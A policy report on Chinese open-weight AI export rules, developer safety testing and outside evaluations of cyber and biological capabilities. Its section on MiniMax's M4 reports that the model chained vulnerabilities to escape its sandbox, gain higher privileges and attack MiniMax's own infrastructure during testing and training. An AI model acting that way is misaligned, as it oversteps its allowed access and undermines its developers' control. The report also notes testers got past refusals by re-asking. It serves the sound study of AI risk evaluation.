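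On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", in a translation quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

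MiniMax confirmed its part the next day in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The registration covered some models MiniMax had recently released and some it still expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker because it comes only from the account.

Headlines that described the two companies as "cleared" were misleading, because registration is not a licence and the announcement describes no assessment that a model has to pass. The main items to register also don't include capability data. The ministries leave the exact fields to an attached form and the online system, which could require more, but a company can apparently register without having tested its model for anything dangerous. Six days would also have given officials very little time for a serious evaluation.

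Even so, registration, unlike filing, required MiniMax to tell a ministry about models before publishing them. The state now has at least a name and a description for some models before their weights are released and can't be recalled. Officials can then ask about capabilities if they choose to.

Observers disagree about where the controls are heading. In a separate commentary for CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri saw a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights. Concordia AI took the opposite view, saying in the title of its 29 October brief that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The automatic licences and quick registrations support Concordia AI's view for now. But once a licensing system exists, the ministries can make it stricter without a new law, so Chilukuri's concern is also reasonable.

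### Proposals to divide models into tiers

Some Chinese legal scholars want the state to decide which models developers may publish. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed or be shared only within a strictly controlled group.

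Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a negative list based on what a model can do. Developers could not publish a model's weights if someone could use them to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Of the Chinese proposals and rules covered here, this comes closest to requiring dangerous-capability evaluations for biology as well as cyber.

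These remain proposals. Cheung and Wang believe that Beijing is moving towards tiers, based partly on a July explainer by Yuyuan Tantian and meetings that month between the commerce ministry and leading developers. But they acknowledge that the idea has not reached legislation. The October draft is milder than Chen's scheme, since it would give frontier models automatic licences for open release, while he would require a security assessment.

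The case for allowing open weights is strong. China has far less computing power than the United States. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent as much. A company that can't serve millions of foreign users can still reach them by publishing its weights so they can run the model on their own hardware, and outside developers will improve it for free. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the best domestic models, which makes it easier to replace Nvidia's chips.

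Releasing models openly also has commercial and diplomatic benefits. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Tech Policy Press suggests that developers who build on Chinese models may view China more favorably and buy more from its cloud companies. Alibaba's Qwen already has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. China has also made access to models part of its offer to developing countries.

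Sovereignty is another argument for open weights, because government agencies, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and train it on classified data only if they have the weights. This is a good reason for the state to have them, but a developer could supply them to Chinese institutions under contract without releasing them to everyone. The closed level of Chen's scheme seems to allow for that.

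A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States already has stronger models. This is a fair point about rival states but less convincing about criminals, who may need only a few copies of a model and can rent the hardware.

The proposals are easiest to defend if the closed level contains very few models, because most releases would then continue as before. Some companies already keep models closed for business reasons, as ByteDance does with Doubao and Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max. But much of the benefit of openness comes from the best models, which attract the most users and are the most useful for chipmakers to design for. These models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities, so closing even a few could lose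 much of that benefit.

Deciding which models belong on the list would also be hard. Almost any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so Huang's criterion would need a threshold, and officials would need a test to apply it. The test would also have to get past the model's refusals. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements may be wrong, and a dangerous model wrongly left off the list would spread worldwide. The October draft mostly avoids the problem for general models by using size and public rankings. These are much easier to check, but only rough guides to whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

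## What Chinese developers test for and disclose before release

### The 2024 commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public more about their models and study the risks of the most advanced systems. The commitments didn't specify how capable a model must be in hacking or biology before a company should delay its launch.

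Alibaba described its testing in an April 2025 report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Before deployment, Alibaba attacks its models with two tools of its own. One simulates attacks on a working service, and the other automatically writes attacks in several languages and over several rounds of conversation. This is more demanding than the single questions in the safety standard. But Concordia AI found that Alibaba's practices mostly served compliance with Chinese rules, and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Alibaba seems to have kept its promise to attack its own models, but mainly to look for the kinds of harm that could cause its filing to fail.

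In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on the safety of its R1 and V3 models. It was the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research detailing its models' safety risks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), and it found open-source systems particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. The paper appeared about eight months after R1's release, too late to help anyone deciding whether to download the model at launch.

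Z.ai and MiniMax had another reason to disclose risks when they prepared to go public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes their listing documents as a new way to see how Chinese developers talk about safety. But a prospectus mainly informs investors about risks to the company, and isn't a substitute for test results on a particular model.

### Nine releases out of 857

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, looked for published safety results for 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Nine models, or 1.1 per cent, had published results by the time they launched. Another 16 got them later, after a median of 42 days and in one case 349. SemiAnalysis found no public results for 813 releases. The Russian security site SecurityLab summarised the study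 in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026).

A release counted only if its developer had published specific results for that version. The results could cover harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, so a developer could count among the nine without having tested for catastrophic risks. Only four of the nine described how safely the model behaves. Three documents included tests of cyber or biological capabilities, and the one for GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of them.

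SecurityLab points out that developers may have run tests without publishing them. This must be common, because the self-assessment reports for filing aren't public. Many of the 813 releases therefore probably had content and refusal tests that SemiAnalysis couldn't see. The study can't show whether any also had unpublished tests for hacking or biological skill.

The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. The nine developers averaged about 95 releases each, so the sample probably includes many minor variants, as well as early models too weak to be dangerous. A count of flagship models from 2026 would be more informative and would probably show a larger share with published results. But old models don't fully explain the lack of published results, because 93 per cent of releases of reasoning models, a fairly recent kind, had none.

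### GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training, according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*. During that training, Z.ai let the model work on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but seems to have been surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them. The model card's description of the result as an "emergent cyber capability" is therefore only partly right. The scores below come from Z.ai's own tests, as reported in DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors. ExploitBench tests whether it can attack hardened software.

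| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | not given | 32.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.6% | 76.5% |

These are dangerous-capability evaluations, and Z.ai published the scores before anyone could download the model. The scores also show why one benchmark isn't enough, since GLM-5.3 scored highest at finding flaws but well below the leading American models at turning them into attacks.

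Z.ai announced the model on a Friday in August 2026, apparently the 14th. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would give selected security partners access in controlled environments.

The delay applied only to the weights. While they were pending, DeepLearning.AI listed GLM-5.3 as available through Z.ai's API and through subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Ordinary customers presumably got the model with Z.ai's safeguards and the partners got a less restricted version, but neither outlet makes this clear. Around the same time, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller related model, and confirmed that it was Ox Alpha, an anonymously released model already popular with developers.

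Z.ai released the full weights on schedule, which means about 28 August if the launch was on the 14th.

A two-week head start can help defenders a little by giving some maintainers time to repair the vulnerabilities found with the model. Z.ai and security teams in China used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SemiAnalysis. The head start does much less to prevent later misuse. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models, and have set no end date for this restriction.

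None of these accounts mentions a regulator asking for the cyber tests, seeing the results before launch or approving the release. The security teams could have included people from state bodies, but the description is too vague to tell. Officials could at least read the scores once they were public, and had two weeks to object before the weights came out.

### M4 and the model MiniMax kept

On 20 November 2026, MiniMax published *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, about a research model it uses only in-house. MiniMax ran the model on a benchmark that includes 135 encryption and related schemes with no known practical attack. These schemes are entries from competitions that the US standards institute NIST held to choose new standards, so most people have never used any of them.

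The model broke several cryptographic schemes. For Waterfall-256, a hash function (which turns any file into a short fingerprint), it found two inputs with the same fingerprint in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core. For the encryption scheme LOCKER, it reduced the main calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. It also forged signatures for a signature scheme by exploiting an error in the official code, which had "&" where it needed "&&".

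CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) notes that these results don't threaten mainstream standards such as AES and RSA. MiniMax has published the attack code but has not released the model through public weights or an API. Qualified researchers can ask for access by email.

M4 followed on 3 December. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion for each token. 爱范儿, whose journalists had access to the model before launch, reports in *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) that the company promised to release the weights in a few weeks.

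*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026, Global Times) gives the most detailed published account of M4's dangerous abilities. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also chained vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox (a closed test environment), gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. In response, MiniMax strengthened its internal defences.

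The company observed this behaviour in benchmark tests and during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. It may therefore have learned some of what it knows about M4 from accidents. This matters for rules on pre-release testing because a model that can attack its developer's systems during training is already dangerous months before launch.

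MiniMax restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and will offer them to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". CoinLab calls the unrestricted version a "cyber edition". The published accounts don't explain what makes an institution compliant or who decides.

They also don't explain how MiniMax weakened the public version. The method will matter a great deal once the weights are released, because users can undo refusal training. Removing the model's ability to find vulnerabilities would be safer but harder, since finding them is close to ordinary programming. According to SecurityLab, M4 wrote a 120,000-line web browser from scratch in 24 hours in one demonstration. A model that can do this can very likely find vulnerabilities too.

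As with GLM-5.3, no source shows that a regulator asked for the tests, saw them or approved the release. M4 may have been among the unreleased models in MiniMax's October export registration, which apparently required no test results.

### DeepSeek's thresholds

DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy on the day M4 came out. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

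DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its website and API because the safeguards on those services aren't included with the weights. It must therefore test, in all four areas and without those safeguards, any model it plans to publish (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). The tests measure what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the countermeasures work (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to do so poses a different problem from one that does.

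DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models and places it in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

| Tier | Capability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled access | Further analysis against a red line, strict countermeasures and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
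| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

The August scores give a rough idea of how the tiers would work. Just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench was 54.4 per cent and the best overall was 78.0. If DeepSeek had set the tiers using that test alone, a new DeepSeek model would have been in L1 with a score of 50, L2 with 60 and L3 with 80. On CyberGym there would have been no middle tier, because GLM-5.3 was both the best open-weight model and the best overall. The choice of test could therefore decide whether a model needs a documented safety margin, but the accounts of the policy don't name the tests.

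The thresholds also rise when a stronger open-weight model is released. A month before GLM-5.3's weights came out, the best open-weight score in the table was Kimi K3's 32.2, and the model that scored 50 would have been in L2. Z.ai's release would have moved it to L1 without any change to the model. A good argument for this is that another model of the same kind adds little risk if attackers can already download something better. But it also means the least cautious developer can lower the requirements for everyone else who follows this rule. Several models may also add more risk than one if they have different strengths or run on cheaper hardware.

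The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and it can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that companies will always enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and a committee of the company's own staff is unlikely to remove that doubt.

The published accounts describe no duty to tell the Chinese state about test results, a tier or a decision to release. DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind instead, because its four areas closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code also uses the term "systemic risk" and asks companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks. If this inference from the wording is right, European law did more than China's filing rules to produce the most specific policy on dangerous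 capabilities from any developer covered here.

### Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Concordia AI reported in a brief of 29 October 2026 that Moonshot has limited the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Any limits on the service can't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded, since Moonshot published the weights in July, but they may still stop attackers who rely on the service.

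According to Ma, who gives no details, Alibaba and Tencent have also disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse. In its 2025 report, Alibaba argued that licences for open-source AI might need stricter limits on use, depending on what the model can do. Such limits are unlikely to deter criminals, though they can deter companies.

In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of a "stripped" Qwen model and attached a revenue share, according to the consultancy Columbus' newsletter *The escape hatch got smaller*. The revenue share suggests Alibaba's reasons were at least partly commercial. ByteDance has a new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in October. The department could lead to better testing, but its existence doesn't show how ByteDance's models perform in tests. ByteDance also has less need to publish test results because it keeps its main model, Doubao, closed.

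### Why there is less about biology

Z.ai and MiniMax have reported nothing about biology comparable to the cyber results for GLM-5.3 and M4. GLM-5.3 scored 91.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that includes biology. A model needs such knowledge to help someone make a pathogen, but the score doesn't show whether it could guide a beginner through the laboratory work. DeepSeek's policy requires biological testing, but the company has not yet disclosed any results.

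Cyber tests are easier to run and grade than biological ones. MiniMax observed in its November report that an attack script either recovers the secret or doesn't, so a wrong answer can't pass for a right one. Biological tests usually need experts to judge whether a model's advice would work, and testers can't safely run the experiment to find out. Chinese developers also sell coding tools, and a model that finds bugs is useful to their customers. A high score for helping with pathogens would draw unwelcome attention without attracting customers.

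The developers must have had warnings. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under China's science ministry wrote that people could misuse AI protein design to create bioweapons or new toxins, according to Concordia AI. Some companies may have tested for this without publishing the results, since the details could help an attacker. A lack of published results is therefore weaker evidence that companies didn't test in biology than in cyber operations. A regulator that relied on public disclosures would also have difficulty telling whether a company had skipped the tests or just not published them.

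### Why hold anything back?

MiniMax had an obvious safety reason for its restrictions, because M4 had attacked its own infrastructure. The restrictions could also cost the company revenue, since security firms might pay well for the full model and MiniMax so far plans to offer the restricted capabilities only to a small group of institutions. They are therefore better evidence of concern about misuse than Z.ai's two-week delay. Z.ai announced the length of its delay in advance, which makes more sense if the aim was to give defenders a head start than if it was to find out whether the model was safe enough to publish.

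There is also a reasonable safety argument for releasing these models. Z.ai says that defenders need open tools because attackers will have them anyway. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards prevented American models from helping. The argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, and GLM-5.3 improved at both.

The commercial motives are equally clear. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises the model, particularly when the warning comes with a record score. ChinaTalk recalled in *China's Mythos Moment* that Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model to match Claude Mythos by the end of the year. MiniMax also needed a success after heavy criticism of M3, its previous flagship, according to 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*. While the weights are unavailable,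 anyone who wants to use the model has to pay the developer or one of its partners.

Political pressure had been building since the summer. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The next day, analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that a regulatory shift might be imminent. The draft export controls followed in October. Developers therefore had good reason to show restraint before the ministries imposed it, and MiniMax's choice of domestic institutions for the full M4 fits the draft's limits on exporting such abilities.

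The state also benefits from the companies' caution. In Ma's article, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications describes the new limits as stricter thresholds for frontier models and "not an abandonment of open sourcing". The newspaper uses the limits to answer foreign critics who call Chinese open models unsafe. Official approval after the fact is weak evidence that officials ordered the restrictions, and either the safety or the commercial motive would have been enough to produce them. But the article suggests that a Chinese developer can now hold back a dangerous capability, and say so publicly, without embarrassing the government.

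## Testing by state-linked institutes, independent groups and foreign governments

A developer that reports its own results chooses which tests to run and which scores to publish. Several outside organisations also test Chinese models, including a think tank under the industry ministry, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, a safety organisation in Beijing, and the British and American governments. Some of them run the dangerous-capability evaluations that filing seems to leave out. Nearly all of them test models that have already been released, so officials who read the results usually learn about a model after its launch.

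### The industry ministry's think tank

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tested 15 open-source coding models for misuse in 2025. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

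The coding tests are the closest CAICT has come to measuring a dangerous capability. CAICT rated two of the 15 models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When non-experts described an attack in words, 9.5 per cent of the models' outputs could do real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attempts to trick them, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

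These figures depend on both what each model can do and how often it refuses, so they show how much damage a user could do with the model as released, but not what it could do without its refusal training.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. The original covered content, resistance to attacks on the model, and the safety of applications. The new version adds AI agents, uses in industries such as energy and finance, and a category for frontier risks, which includes deception, loss of control and "misuse in dangerous domains" (AI Safety in China gives the full list). The last of these presumably covers biological weapons. But CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had earlier called them important.

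A benchmark's list of risks is also a poor guide to what its owner will test. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered less than the original 2024 design and were mainly about hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 were about agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories for the first half of 2026 again covered only some of the risks in version 2.0.

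To take part in the main 2026 round, companies had to register for tests in June and July, followed by certificates and published results. The tests Ding highlights include one on the safety of coding models, one on AI smartphones and one on how much coding an AI can do without help. A company could in principle register a model it hadn't launched yet, but the scheme is voluntary, and a company that expected a bad result could choose not to take part. CAICT also anonymises most of its results. Readers can learn from the 2025 coding report that two models were high risk, but they usually can't match a score to a model. CAICT must know which model got which score, and the ministry above it could know too.

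### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published much more detailed evaluations. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported tests of 18 models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and five Western developers, and all were available by 10 July 2025.

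The lab sorts models using two thresholds from a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as an AI system being able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. Above the red line, it should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. These are a research institute's recommendations, and no Chinese rule covered here requires developers to follow them before launching a model.

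For the cyber tests, the lab gave each model a computer with standard hacking tools. CyBench has 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to break a system and find a hidden string of text. PACEbench, which is closer to a real attack, had 15 scenarios in 2025. Some included secure machines alongside vulnerable ones, some had a firewall, and one required the model to break into one network and use it to reach another.

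The biological tests used written questions. In BioLP-Bench, the model must find a mistake that was inserted into a laboratory protocol and would ruin the experiment. ProtocolQA has multiple-choice questions about how to fix a protocol, and WMDP-Biology has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to engineer viruses. The table shows the best scores.

| Test | Point of comparison | Best model | Best Chinese model |
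|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Yellow line: above 40% | DeepSeek-R1, 25.0% | DeepSeek-R1, 25.0% |
| PACEbench | Yellow line: above 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.7% | DeepSeek-R1, 13.3% |
| BioLP-Bench | Human experts: 38.4% | OpenAI's o4-mini, 45.1% | Alibaba's QwQ-32B, 21.6% |
| ProtocolQA | Human experts: 79.0% | DeepSeek-R1, 76.9% | DeepSeek-R1, 76.9% |
| WMDP-Biology | Human experts: 60.5% | OpenAI's o4-mini, 87.7% | DeepSeek-R1, 86.3% |

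A model had to solve at least 17 CyBench puzzles to cross the yellow line, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 10. No model completed the attack across two networks. The lab therefore put every model in the green zone for cyber offence. But it ran each CyBench puzzle only once per model, with a limit of 30 messages, and a real attacker would keep trying. The lab acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow line. It had no adequate test for the red line, and thought such a test would need realistic simulations of critical infrastructure and the judgement of security experts.

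The biological scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the experts when it could choose from a list of answers, but scored only 20.9 per cent, 17.5 points below them, when it had to find the mistake itself. Someone with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of answers, so BioLP-Bench is probably the better guide to practical help. A regulator can learn little from WMDP-Biology about which models are dangerous because all 18 beat the experts, including a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The expert score also came from only two people, who worked without reference materials.

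The lab also gave models 600 prompts that they should refuse, about infectious diseases and parasites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6 per cent of them, DeepSeek-R1 50.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 12.8 per cent. DeepSeek had entries in the Chinese registries by then, so a developer can evidently get through the process and still publish a model that answers most such prompts. But the company's own service may have had filters that the lab's tests did not include, so the results aren't direct evidence about the chatbot that officials tried.

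The lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, which is much weaker than finding that they were in it. Finding out would require studying whether people with access to a model do better at the relevant tasks than people without it, and the lab used automated tests as a cheaper substitute. Still, a state-backed Chinese institute has measured knowledge relevant to biological weapons in named Chinese models and published the scores.

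### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), also at the Shanghai lab, published an update under the same title in February. It covered newer models, including ones from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and ByteDance, but only five of the seven areas. It did not update biology or chemistry, so the series' biological results still described models from before mid-July 2025.

PACEbench grew to 32 scenarios, and each model now had five attempts at each. The overall score weights attacks on a single flaw at 20 per cent, networks with several machines at 30 per cent, chains of attacks at 30 per cent, and targets behind up-to-date firewalls at 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with 0.190. All models scored below 0.5, the yellow line from 2025, although the benchmark had changed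 too much for a strict comparison.

The report contradicts itself on whether any model got past the firewalls. According to the text, none did, but the table of scores shows one success in three for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1. For MiniMax-M2.1, that success contributes 0.067 of a total of 0.153, so its score would fall by more than two fifths if the text is right. A ByteDance model is also described as the weakest in the text, but two models score lower in the table. The numbers are probably more reliable than the prose, because much of the discussion repeats the 2025 report almost word for word. A regulator would still want to check with the lab before relying on either.

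Results like these also go out of date quickly. In February, MiniMax-M2.1 could do little against a network with several machines. By December, the company's M4 model had attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. A regulator that judged the company's next models by the February score would have badly underestimated them.

### An association and an independent monitor

The China AI Safety and Development Association seems to have no testing programme of its own. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its members carry out the evaluations. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its most visible work has been to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, and foreign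 officials can contact it to talk to Chinese experts.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the Shanghai lab's framework, launched a public Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform uses existing benchmarks to assess what leading Chinese and foreign models can do, and how well their safeguards work, in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

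Concordia AI's platform uses standard benchmarks, so it can compare many models cheaply and repeat the comparison as new ones appear. But these benchmarks have the same problems as the question sets that the Shanghai lab used, and a high score would need a more careful follow-up test. Concordia AI also can't test a model until it gets access, and it can't require a developer to respond.

The platform's results have a reasonable chance of reaching officials anyway. The Communist Party's People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper both covered the platform soon after its launch, according to AI Safety in China, which Concordia AI publishes.

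### The British and American test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 but before it published the weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, released the results of a joint test that covered only the model's cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model the two bodies had tested, but well behind the leading American models.

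The testers used ExploitBench to see whether K3 could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The benchmark gives partial credit for each stage, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker wants. K3 never reached the last stage, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3 scored 32 per cent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Z.ai published the same scores in August, so the results give some support to Z.ai's figures unless the company took them from the same source.

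The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. But the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

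K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had the American models' safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This makes the comparison of capabilities fairer, but an ordinary customer of an American company would get less help than the scores suggest.

The test was preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their usual evaluations, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They published no biological results.

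For four days before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, anyone in Beijing could read a detailed assessment of the Chinese model by two foreign governments. This was the state's last chance to ask Moonshot to delay the upload or change the model before release. No published account shows that officials considered doing so.

### How far open-weight models trail

In the same month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. The institute finds a closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counts the months between their releases.

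For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, a gap of seven months. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

The estimated gap of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro is less consistent. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier, so its gap there was more than seven months. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers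 only cyber capabilities, not biology.

A cheaper model also lets an attacker make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, someone could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help with a step the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

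By December open models had become much more capable, but the gap between them and closed models was about the same size. In spring 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and in July it was unclear whether open models would repeat them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new and better-defended networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

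The British result appeared on 8 December, after Moonshot had published the model's weights. China's temporary export registration was in force when the weights were published, so the commerce ministry had probably heard of the model by then, though not necessarily of any test results.

Chinese officials could use AISI's estimate to plan ahead, though AISI did not design it for that. If open models match closed ones after about half a year, tests of today's American models give a rough forecast of what Chinese companies will soon want to release. Officials would then have time to prepare, even without early access to any Chinese model. They still wouldn't know which company's model will reach that level first, or whether a particular release has an unexpected skill.

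### Who gets a model early, and who hears the results

The table compares the testers on the two points that matter most to a regulator. The last column lists how results could reach the CAC, though no tester is known to have a duty to report to it before a launch.

| Tester | Biological or cyber tests | Access to Chinese models | Possible route to the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Cyber misuse of coding models, with wider misuse tests planned | Published models in 2025, and models that companies choose to register in 2026 | The industry ministry and TC260 |
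| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Both, but biology only in 2025 | After release | TC260 and published reports |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None of its own | None of its own | Its members |
| Concordia AI | Both | After release | Published results and press coverage |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber | After launch, and in K3's case before the weights | Published results |

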